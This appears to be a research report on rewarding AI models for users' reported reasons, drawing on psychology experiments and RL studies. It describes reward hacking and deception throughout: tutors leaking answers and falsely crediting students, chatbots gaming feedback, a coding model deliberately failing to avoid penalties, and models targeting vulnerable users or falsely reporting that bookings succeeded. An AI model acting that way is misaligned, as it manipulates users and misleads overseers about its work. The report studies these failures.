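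Similarly, a user can hold a reason that didn't change their mind. Dana might drop her view because the assistant sounded sure of itself, and only afterwards understand its argument well enough to use it on the lottery plan. If she says the argument changed her mind, she is wrong about the cause, but she does hold the reason. The argument could also have changed her mind even though she can't apply it to anything. Nisbett and Wilson's experiments concern what caused a judgement, so they give us grounds to doubt a user's account of what changed their mind, but they aren't evidence about whether the user holds the reason they report.

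### Defending a choice they did not make

People can also explain a choice that they never made. In experiments on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's recorded choice, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between faces and then secretly switched the chosen face for the other. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reviews this work. Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring a face they had turned down. When the researchers reversed people's answers to questions about moral and political issues, participants noticed in a third to a half of cases. Some of those who didn't notice defended the opposite of what they had just said.

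The switch can also affect what people do next. In later experiments by the same researchers, the false choices of faces carried over into later choices, and reversed political answers shifted people's voting intentions. On this evidence, the changes outlast the swap, but they may not last for weeks, since Wu doesn't give a duration for either effect.

In March 2026, Wu extended the method to the kind of judgments that developers use to train assistants. Wu recruited 50 people through a website for paid research participants, and each person picked the better AI reply in 20 pairs. After half of these choices, they had to explain their choice on a page that showed only one reply, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." For each person, four of these ten pages showed the reply they had rejected.

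The 50 participants had four swapped trials each, 200 in total. They pointed out the swap in 18 trials and missed it or didn't mention it in the other 182 (91%). Thirty-nine participants pointed out none of their swaps. Wu then sorted the explanations by what they referred to.

| What the explanation referred to | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
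| The reply on the page, which the person had rejected | 42 | Praise for a clear list of steps, which only the swapped reply contained |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus's plans, which were missing from the reply on the page |
| Nothing specific to either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

The cases in the second row are most like a coached rationale. One participant read two replies to the question of why Lucifer is known as the morning star, and chose the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other reply, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised this rejected reply as specific and accurate, and gave its point about brightness as a reason.

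The explanations on undetected trials were about as long as those for genuine choices, and people took about as long to write them. A developer therefore couldn't find the borrowed reasons by looking for short or quick answers.

But the 91% figure makes borrowing look far more common than it was. Of the 182 undetected swaps, only 42 (23%) led to an explanation based on the swapped reply. Another 69 led to an explanation that fitted the person's real choice. Wu takes these as a sign of implicit detection, but these people may simply have believed the heading and written from memory about the reply they liked, without rereading the page. If so, they gave their real reason and didn't notice that the text beside it was wrong. The other 71 explanations were vague and would get a low q whatever their origin.

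The counts are also approximate. Language models did the sorting, with manual checks. A second review, focused on the borrowed explanations, reclassified 13 trials.

### Did the annotators really not notice?

Some of the people who did not object to a swap may still have noticed it. Wu cites recent research on pupil size suggesting that people sometimes register a swap without reporting it. In the annotation study, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. Eleven objected to at least one swap, and nine others described the manipulation only in a questionnaire afterwards.

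Wu argues that whether an annotator was fooled or merely silent hardly matters in practice, because the company collecting the annotations gets the same wrong label either way. The difference matters more for a reason-based update reward. An annotator who sees that something is wrong and writes an explanation anyway is going along with it, much like a user who types "you're right" to end a conversation. Telling annotators that honest answers are welcome might help in that case, but it can't help those who haven't noticed anything wrong.

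The page told people that they had chosen this reply and rejected explanations that were too short, so a paid worker who suspected a glitch may have found it easier to describe the text on the screen than to complain. Wu rejects this possibility, citing an earlier choice-blindness study, but didn't test it in this one. The scoring may have added to the problem, because it counted annotators as not having noticed if they criticized the displayed reply without saying that they hadn't picked it. Paying people to flag errors would have helped distinguish real blindness from compliance.

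Dana would probably be harder to fool than these annotators, who were comparing short texts they had no stake in. She had an opinion about admission tests before the conversation began, and people notice swaps of their moral and political answers much more often than swaps of faces. Still, an assistant can do something close to a swap in an ordinary chat by writing "As you pointed out" about something Dana never said. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that a fair number of users will accept such a false attribution and then argue from it.

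### Language models misled about their own choices

The same problem could affect the language models in a training system, such as the judge or a simulated user. Wu gave a version of the test to 15 models. Each model compared two replies, picked one and explained its choice. Wu then calmly congratulated the model on preferring the other reply and asked what made that one stronger.

Nine of the models went along with this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33%. In one case from a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 had called a reply unhelpful and repetitive, but after the false credit it praised the same reply as focused and clear.

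The models had an advantage over the human annotators because their input still included their earlier explanations. Wu therefore ran a version in which each model's first answer gave only its choice, without reasoning. Four models then accepted false credit significantly more often, with DeepSeek-R1's rate rising from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models were almost perfect in both versions, so some evidently didn't need their earlier reasoning to reject false credit.

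Openly pressing the models to change their choice worked much better than falsely crediting them with the other choice. A third version of the message correctly stated the model's choice, but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the 13 models with usable data, the median model gave way 91.4% of the time.

This is another reason to distrust simulated users. If they yield to a plain "I think you should reconsider", an assistant can learn to get verbal concessions from them by insisting, and they can then supply a fluent reason for each concession. However, the models in Wu's experiment, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, were acting as judges and might behave differently as users. Newer models may also yield less readily.

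### Forgetting who had the idea

People can remember an argument well and forget who made it. Psychologists distinguish memory of an idea from *source memory*, memory of where it came from. According to the *source monitoring framework*, the dominant account of source memory, people infer where an idea came from instead of retrieving a stored label. They use qualities of the memory, such as what they saw or heard, when and where it happened, how they felt and what mental work they did. If they don't have enough of these clues, they rely on cruder ones, such as how familiar the idea seems or how easily it comes to mind.

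In Dana's first conversation, she had to search for her answer, so her memory of it should include some trace of that search, along with the cousin. In the second, she read the argument in the same plain text as everything else in the chat, which gives her little clue about where it came from. When she rewrites the argument in her own words, she also adds traces of her own effort to an idea that wasn't hers.

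*The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people remember such things after working with a chatbot. The study gave 184 people eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and asked for five ideas on each, with one to three keywords per idea. Participants came up with ideas alone for half the problems and took them from a chatbot for the other half. They then expanded each idea into a sentence, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot's text. The software blocked pasting when they worked alone. When they used the chatbot, they had to paste its text and could edit it only by deleting.

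About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never worked on. The ideas were not on the screen. For each sentence they recognized, participants said whether they had come up with the idea on their own or with AI support. Those were the only two options, so the error rates below are 100% minus the rates of correct answers.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Error |
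|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 8% credited to the AI |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 62% claimed as the person's own |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 36% credited to the AI |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 21% claimed as the person's own |

The second row is the closest to a coached rationale, because the AI supplied the idea and the person put it into words. Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer were 95% lower in that case than when people did everything themselves. The odds, or the ratio of right to wrong answers, were about 12 to 1 when people worked alone (92.4% against 7.6%) and about 0.6 to 1 when they expanded the AI's idea (37.7% against 62.3%).

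Accuracy in the second row was 37.7%, which is worse than chance, so people can't just have forgotten and guessed. Zindulka and colleagues used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. It estimated that participants who had forgotten where an idea came from would guess "AI" 43% of the time. Someone who had forgotten everything and guessed at that rate would still have scored higher than 37.7%.

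The wording probably misled them. They were looking at a sentence they had written themselves, and most (58%) said that style could help them tell which texts came from the AI. The third row also fits this explanation, because people attributed more than a third of their own ideas to the AI when it had written the sentence. Vanity would not explain that error, though it would explain why people claim the AI's ideas.

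When participants had expanded an AI idea themselves, they rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 and were no more confident when right than when wrong.

The week's delay limits what we can infer from this about a reward. Dana gives her reason in the same chat, minutes after reading the argument, and can scroll up to see who said what. She should remember where her reason came from much better than people sorting through 40 ideas a week later. The finding applies more directly to a developer who questions users again after a delay to test whether they still hold their reasons. By then, users' answers about where those reasons came from may be very unreliable.

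The experiment also didn't examine whether people understood the ideas they claimed, though many probably did, having just written a sentence about each one. So it is good evidence that people sincerely report an AI's ideas as their own, which is one part of a coached rationale, but it doesn't show whether they hold those ideas.

### Arguing oneself into a view

Arguing for a position can move the speaker towards it, which psychologists call *self-persuasion*. In the classic experiments, researchers asked people to write an essay against their own opinion and then measured the opinion again. As Nisbett and Wilson summarize the results, writers typically moved towards the essay's position if they had little outside reason to write it or believed they had a free choice, but those who were ordered to write it or were paid a lot didn't.

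The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance. Having argued for something you don't believe is uncomfortable if you had no good excuse, such as a large payment, and you can relieve the discomfort by starting to believe it.

Dana has no such excuse, because nobody makes her type "money buys those even more easily" or pays her for it. The reward depends on users writing out their reasons, so it will favour assistants that get them to do this, and some users may become convinced as they write. This would fit the testing-essay experiment, in which writing with a biased assistant shifted opinions more than reading its arguments did.

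The old experiments involved whole essays, whereas Dana writes a sentence or two. They also date from before 1977, and a developer would want to see the effect of free choice hold up in a large modern replication before relying on it. If self-persuasion does occur, Dana's update could be real while her reason is still a coached rationale, and the reward would not distinguish the update from the reason. For example, writing the sentence might lead her to doubt the plan to drop tests, but she might still use that sentence against the lottery, where it doesn't apply.

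People who have persuaded themselves may also be unaware that their opinion has changed. Bem and McConnell (1970) had people write essays of this kind and then asked what their opinion had been a week earlier. The control group remembered accurately. The essay writers' opinions had changed substantially, but they reported that they had held their new opinion all along.

In a 1973 experiment, Goethals and Reckman found the same when the arguments came from somebody else. They surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including whether schools should bus children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed about busing into groups of three and added to each group a fourth student, who secretly worked for them and had prepared arguments for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing ended up against it.

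Goethals and Reckman then asked the students to recall their original answers, and reminded them that the researchers had these on file and would check. On average, the students who had favoured busing remembered having opposed it. None said the discussion had changed their position. Most said it had made them more aware of the issues or given them support for what they already thought.

Those students had absorbed the arguments they were given and took them as support for what they thought was a long-held view. Under R = u × q, an assistant that had the same effect would get no reward, because users who don't know their view has shifted won't report an update. The reward would therefore miss some of the most thoroughly persuaded users. It would be good for an assistant to learn to remind people of what they said at the start, which could help some of them notice and report the change.

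### Asking users whether the reason is theirs

A developer might try to deal with coached rationales by asking users whether they came up with the reason themselves, and rewarding the assistant only when they say yes. This would catch coached rationales when users know whether the reason was their own and are willing to say so. It could also catch some cases where users notice a mistake but go along with it, as a few of Wu's annotators may have done.

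Figures from Zindulka and colleagues show how often people could wrongly claim an AI's idea as their own without lying. For every 100 sentences in which people expanded their own ideas, they would claim about 92 of the ideas as their own a week later. For every 100 in which they expanded the AI's ideas, they would claim about 62. With equal numbers of each, about 40% of the claims (62 of 154) would be wrong. Asking immediately should lower that share, but nobody appears to have measured by how much.

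A user can therefore be completely sincere in reporting a coached reason as their own. The question might even make matters worse once training begins. The assistant would no longer be rewarded for arguments that users remember as the assistant's, but it could still be rewarded for asking leading questions, restating what users say and giving them false credit, which users are less likely to recognize as help.

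## How training can teach an assistant to supply reasons

Assistants routinely explain things to people, so some users will end up with reasons the assistant supplied, whatever reward a developer chooses. Training with R = u × q would make this more common if supplying a reason gets a higher average reward than drawing one out of the user.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that when the assistant asks questions, 30% of users report an update, and their reasons score 0.5. When it supplies arguments, 50% report one, and their reasons, mostly the assistant's own words, score 0.9. The average score is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for asking and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for supplying arguments, three times as much.

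### One training step

The training program runs 20 conversations that all start with Dana's opening message about admission tests. The assistant has no settled habit yet. It asks questions in 10 of them and supplies an argument in the other 10, which happens to match the percentages exactly.

| What happened | Conversations | Reward for each | Difference from the average (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
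| Assistant asked questions, user reported an update | 3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Assistant asked questions, no update | 7 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Assistant supplied an argument, user reported an update | 5 | 0.9 | +0.6 |
| Assistant supplied an argument, no update | 5 | 0 | −0.3 |

The program makes the replies in each conversation more or less likely according to the last column. The three successful conversations with questions make asking questions slightly more likely, but the seven failures outweigh them. The total is −1.5 for asking questions and +1.5 for supplying arguments, so the assistant will probably supply an argument slightly more often in the next batch.

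Training continues to discourage questions as supplied arguments become more common. Once nearly every conversation contains a supplied argument, the average reward is close to 0.45. A conversation in which questions work then earns only 0.05 more than the average, while one in which they fail earns 0.45 less.

Both parts of the reward favor supplying reasons. If the judge gave every reason 0.5, supplying them would still earn 0.25, more than asking questions would, because more users report an update. Under the original scores, asking questions would earn more only if supplied arguments persuaded fewer than one user in six.

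This can happen even if the assistant doesn't intend to deceive anyone and the developer has no bad motives. The program would make the same adjustments if the assistant couldn't tell Dana's reasons from its own. After training, each of the assistant's replies might be a clear, accurate and friendly explanation, so a reviewer looking for lies would find nothing wrong.

Training can only strengthen a habit that sometimes appears. If the assistant supplied an argument in one conversation in a hundred, about four in five batches of 20 conversations would contain no example to reinforce. But these models explain things by default. The untrained maths tutor in the next study gave away the solution in more than a quarter of its dialogues, even though it had been instructed not to.

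### A maths tutor that gave away the answers

The closest measured case comes from tutoring. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor a simulated student and rewarded it when the student could solve the problem afterwards.

The tutor was initially Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, and a similar model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, played the student. The 10,000 training problems were ones the student solved between 1% and 60% of the time without help. For each problem, the program ran eight complete dialogues. After each dialogue, the student wrote eight solutions with the dialogue still in its context, and the solve rate was the fraction of those solutions that were correct.

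A third language model then judged the dialogue. It checked whether the tutor had given away too much and whether its style was suitable, which ruled out long lectures, for example. The reward was

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1) × λ

where r_sol is the solve rate and r_ped is 1 if the dialogue passed every check and 0 if it failed any. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. A dialogue that passes earns its solve rate, and one that fails earns its solve rate minus λ.

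For example, suppose the solve rate is 0.9 when the tutor tells the student the answer and 0.5 when it gives hints. With λ = 0, telling gets a reward 0.4 higher than giving hints. With λ = 0.5, a tutor caught telling gets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so hints are better. With λ = 1.5, a tutor caught telling gets 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained several tutors, each with a different penalty, and tested them all on 500 new problems. A judge model from a different family counted how often the tutors gave away the solution.

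| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (percentage points) | Dialogues in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

The tutor trained with no penalty had the highest solve rate in the table. But training also roughly tripled the share of dialogues in which it gave away the solution, although its instructions told it never to reveal the answer. In one of these dialogues, the tutor's opening message works through an equation case by case and ends with the final answer.

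The λ = 0 row resembles R = u × q, since neither reward takes account of who did the work. At λ = 1.5, by contrast, the tutor rarely gave away the solution by this judge's count, and it still raised the solve rate by nearly twice as much as the untrained model did. A reward can therefore improve a tutor's hints as well as its habit of telling, if the penalty for telling is large enough.

But even a tutor trained with a penalty could coach. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present a dialogue from the λ = 0.75 tutor as an example of good guidance. In the problem, someone who meant to square a number on a calculator pressed the square-root key instead and got 9, and the student has to say what the answer should have been. The tutor says that the original number must be 9² and has the student work out that this is 81. It then says that 81 would have been the correct answer, adds that it isn't giving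 the answer away, and asks the student for it. The student says 81, and the tutor replies, "You've figured it out on your own."

The tutor had stated that answer one message earlier. It is also wrong, because the original number was 81 and its square is 6,561. Checking against an answer key would reveal the maths mistake but not the false credit.

### A stricter count

Two of the same researchers returned to the problem a year later in *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), which uses a stricter standard for *handover*. Handover means giving the student the solution, either outright or by leaving only a trivial step. In the paper's own training, a tutor fails if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, or if it asks a question that contains the key step, such as "What do you get when you factor out x?"

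When they had a separate language model assess the earlier tutor, it found handover in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the model that tutor had started from. These numbers come from different instructions and test conditions, so we can't compare them directly with the 2025 table, but they make the penalty look much less successful. A likely explanation is that the penalty discouraged only the kinds of telling that the first judge could recognize.

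For their new tutors, Macina and colleagues tested the simulated student on a new problem and let it see only its own side of the dialogue. Telling the student the answer should then be useless, because the student can't see the tutor's words during the test. But during development, they saw tutors tell the student the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer on the student's side of the dialogue. They call this "answer-echo laundering".

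This is the closest thing to an observed case of the failure this report describes. The reward depended on what the student wrote, and a tutor dictated what to write. But the evidence is a single sentence in an appendix, and Macina and colleagues don't say how often it happened or give an example. The student was also a language model doing maths.

Macina and colleagues also trained a small tutor without the rule that withholds the reward when a judge detects handover. It handed over the solution in 61% of dialogues, compared with 31% for the same model trained with the rule. The simulated student learned about equally well from both. On average, it closed roughly 23% of the gap between its earlier score and a perfect one with the tutor trained without the rule, and 25% with the other. The researchers conclude that, without the rule, handover made no difference to the reward, so training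 did not discourage it.

That result extends the argument about R = u × q. In the worked example, training makes the assistant supply reasons more often because doing so earns more reward. But if users were equally open to both styles and the judge scored both kinds of reason alike, training would not change how often the assistant supplies reasons. This part of the study used one model size and one training run per version, so another run might give somewhat different figures.

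### When the reward comes from real people

Language models played the students in both tutoring studies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training at Meta in which the reward was based on feedback from the public. Users of the company's chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would get hearts. They then trained chatbots to do well on that prediction, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on live users.

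| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

The chatbots had learned to say goodbye. One replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye several times in a row, mostly when the user's messages were unclear.

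The program began using "bye" more often because people often leave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to have a heart. The goodbye was usually a sign that the conversation had gone well, but the program had only the link between the word and the heart, so it used the word more. Sign-offs probably account for only part of the 28% rise. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone.

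A good reported reason is a sign of the same kind. An assistant can learn in training to produce one without the thinking that usually leads to it, just as Meta's chatbots produced goodbyes without the pleasant conversation.

Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. These questions were mostly closing offers such as "How can I help you further?", and the training didn't reward reasons, so the result doesn't show that a reward for reason-based updates would have the same effect. But an assistant needs to ask questions to draw out a user's own reasons, and here training for something else had the side effect of reducing them.

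Training can also make an assistant ask more questions for a bad reason. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, trains its coding model Composer on how users respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the model began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward over code it hadn't written. The rate of edits fell until the company noticed and changed the reward. A developer therefore can't assume that an assistant that asks many questions is leaving the thinking to the user.

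Jackson and colleagues argue that shortcuts like this are less likely to succeed when real people supply the reward, because people trying to get something done accept fewer flaws than a simulation does. That is reasonable for code, because a programmer soon notices when an edit is missing or broken. But Dana would probably have little to complain about, since she has a tidy argument that seems true and that she believes is hers. In the writing experiments, most people thought their biased assistant was balanced. People who get their reasons from an assistant might be among its most satisfied users.

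### Learning which users to target

An average over all users can hide a behavior that the assistant shows to only a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration of this with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings, including therapy-style chats and travel booking.

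The model behaved almost entirely well at first. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rated encouragement highly. In the booking service, it learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the tool had failed and the user couldn't see the failure.

Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from descriptions of their character and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language no longer showed any difference between this model and the original.

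A reason-based update reward could lead to a similar split. Some users readily repeat an argument, and others resist as soon as they feel that someone is arguing with them. An assistant that could tell them apart would get the most reward by supplying reasons to the first group and asking the second group questions. A developer who read a random sample of conversations would see a mixture of styles and might take it for good teaching.

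Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. Removing the conversations that another model judged harmful worked better. In the booking service, however, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead tried to talk users out of travelling, which the judging model was less likely to flag. Similarly, a rule against stating arguments might push an assistant towards asking leading questions.

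Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified the harmful advice by saying it would be good for the user. This is weak evidence of what the model intended, because what a model writes may not reflect how it arrives at a reply. But it suggests that a developer who searched an assistant's written reasoning for a plan to mislead Dana might find only a wish to help her think.

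Researchers have since found that the result depends on the model and the setting. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models in three settings adapted from the 2024 study, with half the users open to exploitation. Larger models exploited these users less than smaller models did in the therapy setting, but more when users asked a general chatbot for advice or discussed politics with it.

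Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the difference to the cues in each setting. The therapy prompt gave the model the role of a therapist and explicitly described the user's weaknesses, and both seem to have made larger models more cautious. In the advice setting, the only cue was how much users seemed to want approval, based on their messages, and larger models were better at detecting and using it. Conversations about opinions are probably closer to the advice setting, since people rarely say how easy they are to persuade.

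Eshuijs and colleagues also found that earlier safety training gave some protection. Two models without it exploited users in the therapy setting about as much as the smallest chat models did, despite being several times larger. Their explanation is that later training strengthens replies the model already produces, and a safety-trained model rarely produces harmful ones. I would not expect this to protect Dana, because safety training teaches models not to encourage drug use, and there is no obvious reason it would discourage them from explaining an argument.

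When they analysed which features of a reply went with higher ratings, they found that asking the user a question raised the score in both the therapy and the advice settings. The simulated users were rating their satisfaction, not the quality of their reasons, but the result still suggests that asking users for their reasons doesn't always lead to lower ratings.

Instructions alone offer weak protection. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models acting as sellers, political candidates and social media users to win over simulated audiences. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. This happened even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. The maths tutor trained without a penalty similarly ignored its instructions.

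### How well the comparison holds

The tutoring study is the best available evidence on the possible effects of using R = u × q, but giving Dana an argument differs from giving a student the answer to a maths problem.

A program can check a maths answer against a key, so a tutor that tells the student the answer is rewarded only if the answer is correct. A judge can also catch the tutor giving the answer away by searching for a particular number. Because there is no key for the reasons users report, the judge has to decide whether the argument sounds good, and a false but convincing argument may score as well as a true one. It would also be harder to penalise the assistant for supplying an argument, because a claim such as "money buys good essays" can be worded in countless ways.

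In another respect, the maths example exaggerates the danger. The simulated student solved only about a quarter of the problems without help, so the tutor could gain a lot by telling it the answer. There are many decent reasons for being less sure about admission tests, whereas a hard maths problem may have only one answer, and Dana found a reason after two questions. If most people can find a good enough reason with a little prompting, an assistant gains less by supplying one than the tutor gained by giving the answer.

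Simulated students are also likely to copy more readily than people. In the 2025 study, the student was told that it would be tested and should cooperate with the teacher, who knew more maths. A language model given the full solution can repeat each step without getting bored, losing track or taking offence. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that such students don't have the limited memory, feelings or typical misconceptions of human learners. Neither group has tested its tutors on real students.

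This makes the 89.5% a poor guide to how a tutor trained on real children would behave. It is less reassuring about an assistant trained on simulated users and then released, which is cheaper than training on real people. That assistant would learn its habits from users who copy easily, then bring those habits to people like Dana. The writing experiments suggest that some of those people would repeat its arguments, while the rest would get an assistant that lectures them.

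Real users can also argue back or leave. If they dislike being told what to think, the 50% in the worked example could be far too high, and below about 17%, questions have the advantage. Training on real conversations would reflect this and favour whichever approach those users accept. That might be open questions, but it could equally be leading questions or false credit, since these feel less like being told what to think.

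When a user closes the window without sending a final message, whether that counts against the assistant depends on how the developer records the conversation. Giving it a reward of 0 penalizes the assistant for driving the user away, while discarding it as incomplete removes that penalty. Cursor made a similar mistake when it threw out examples in which its Composer model had issued a faulty command. The model learned to issue faulty commands on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, until the company began counting them as failures. An assistant trained only on finished conversations could likewise lose every user who resists its arguments and still score well, because only the users who stay and repeat those arguments would be counted.

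## Tracing a reported reason back through the conversation

Dana's final message doesn't show where her reason came from, but the messages before it often do. A developer who keeps the whole conversation can look for the first place each part of the reason appears and check who wrote it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the reported reason into separate claims, including any it takes for granted.
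2. Compare the wording of each claim with every earlier message, from both the user and the assistant.
3. Compare the meaning of each claim with the same messages, to find versions in other words.
4. Record the earliest message that contains the claim, and who wrote it.

Dana's reason contains three claims. Two are explicit: universities without the test would rely on essays and activities, and money buys those more easily than test scores. The phrase "even more easily" implies the third, that money also helps with test scores.

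| Claim | First mention when the assistant asked questions | First mention when the assistant supplied the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Money helps with test scores | Dana's opening message | Dana's opening message |
| Without the test, universities would rely on essays and activities | Dana, when she listed what else they could look at | The assistant's first reply |
| Money buys those more easily | Dana's final message | The assistant's first reply |

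The versions end with similar messages but have different traces. Even in the second version, one of the three claims was Dana's own, so a trace can show that the assistant supplied only part of a reason.

A program that compares wording usually ignores very common words and reduces the rest to their stems, so that "buys" and "buying" both count as "buy". "Money buys those even more easily" becomes "money", "buy" and "easily". All three appear in the assistant's argument in the second version, and none appear in its questions in the first.

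This comparison takes little compute, but it misses paraphrases. If the assistant had told Dana that wealthy parents can pay a consultant to polish a personal statement, it would have supplied her point without using any of those three words. To catch paraphrases, a developer needs an LLM judge or a person to compare meanings. The LLM judge may not fully solve the problem, since some of Wu's models were easy to mislead about their own choices.

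The program also has to find the earliest mention rather than the closest match. *Tokengeist* (2026), which presents a way to trace a language model's answers back through a long conversation, warns that such methods can stop at a nearby summary and miss the original source. The same could happen with users' reasons. If Dana makes a point early on and the assistant later sums it up neatly, her final message may resemble the summary more than her original message. A program that stopped at the summary would credit the assistant with Dana's idea.

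A trace works well for catching false credit. When the assistant writes "As you pointed out, essays are easier to buy than test scores", the program can check whether Dana ever said so. It should also identify a restatement that adds a new claim. Inline suggestions are harder to trace because the finished text doesn't show which words the user typed and which they accepted, so the developer would need a separate record of the suggestions.

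A user may already have had a reason in mind when the assistant stated it first. Baldwin was already arguing for AI in hospitals when the bot mentioned rare symptoms, and might have been thinking of the same point. A developer could ask users to list their reasons before the conversation, as Röttger and colleagues did before showing people a model's paragraph, and treat anything on the list as the user's own. This would help, although few people can list everything they know about a subject on request.

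A trace also can't show whether Dana holds a reason that the assistant supplied, so it doesn't separate coached rationales from ordinary learning.

### How much honest explanations echo

People who explain why they changed their minds naturally repeat some of what convinced them. A developer can't tell whether an overlap is suspicious without knowing how much to expect when people are candid.

ChangeMyView is an obvious place to trace reported reasons because the forum's rules require anyone who awards a comment a delta for changing their mind to explain the change. The explanation, the argument that prompted it and the poster's original opinion are therefore all on the same page. In *What Gets Echoed?*, Atkinson, Srinivasan and Tan (2019) collected about 36,000 of these explanations from the forum's first six years. The explanations averaged 80 words, compared with 218 for the comments that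 had changed people's minds and 299 for the original posts.

On average, 59.8% of the words in an explanation had already appeared in the original post or the persuasive comment, while 39.0% of the words in a persuasive comment had appeared in the post it answered. Both figures include words like "the", which almost any two English texts share. When Atkinson and colleagues counted only content words, or left out direct quotations, explanations still reused more than comments did. Part of the gap probably arises because an explanation can match either of two texts, while a comment can match only one.

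The explanations drew more on the persuader's comment than on the poster's original post. A word that appeared only in the comment had a 13.5% chance of being used in the explanation, compared with 8.6% for a word that appeared only in the post.

A detector that flagged every explanation whose wording overlaps heavily with the other person's argument would flag much of ChangeMyView, where people openly thank someone for an argument. Someone else supplied most of these reasons, but the poster usually isn't claiming them as their own and may well believe them. The forum therefore gives a baseline for candid explanations of somebody else's argument, but not for how much a user's wording would overlap with the assistant's if the user had worked out the reason alone. To estimate that, a developer could compare users' reasons with what an assistant said to *other* people about the same topic, since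 any overlap there would come from the shared subject.

One of the explanations shows why meaning matters as well as wording. The poster had complained that most hit musicians are bad, partly because many don't write their own songs. A commenter replied that people use music for different purposes, such as dancing or background listening. The poster awarded a delta, said they had never looked at music that way, and added that an artist doesn't necessarily have to write the song.

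The poster's original complaint contained the words "artist", "write" and "song". A program that matched only words might therefore classify this last claim as the poster's from the start, even though the poster had first argued the opposite.

### Which words people repeat

If echoing followed a regular pattern, a developer could estimate how much to expect in each conversation and look for anything beyond it. Atkinson and colleagues found some patterns. People were most likely to repeat words that were very common or very rare across the forum. They also tended to repeat words from near the end of a post or comment, perhaps because writers save their strongest points for last.

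Reuse also varied with a word's grammatical role. Verbs from the persuasive comment were more likely than other words to reappear, while verbs from the original post were less likely. Among content words, subjects and objects showed the opposite pattern, with people favouring those from their own post over those from the comment. Posters seem to take up what the commenter said about things but keep talking about the things they raised themselves. If so, it is less typical for a user to copy the assistant's subject, verb and object together, and this might be a better warning sign than total overlap, though nobody appears to have tried using it.

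Atkinson and colleagues then trained models to predict which words an explanation would repeat. They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of repeated words that a model finds with the share of its predictions that are right. A model that found 29% of the repeated words, and was right in 29% of its predictions, would score 0.29. The best model scored 0.286 on content words, compared with 0.116 for random guessing. It did much better on very common words, scoring 0.600 against 0.205.

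The patterns are real but too weak to predict what a particular person will repeat. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of the choice may be random, and cite Nisbett and Wilson's doubts about whether people know their own reasons.

The words that were easiest to predict are also the least useful for tracing. Across all words, the model scored 0.63 on those that appeared in both the post and the comment, but only 0.271 on those that appeared in the comment alone. Words that appear in both are often just the vocabulary of the topic. In a conversation about admissions, Dana and the assistant will both say "test" and "university" regardless of who thinks of the argument. A tracing program should give little weight to words the user had already used, and more to an unusual word the assistant introduced.

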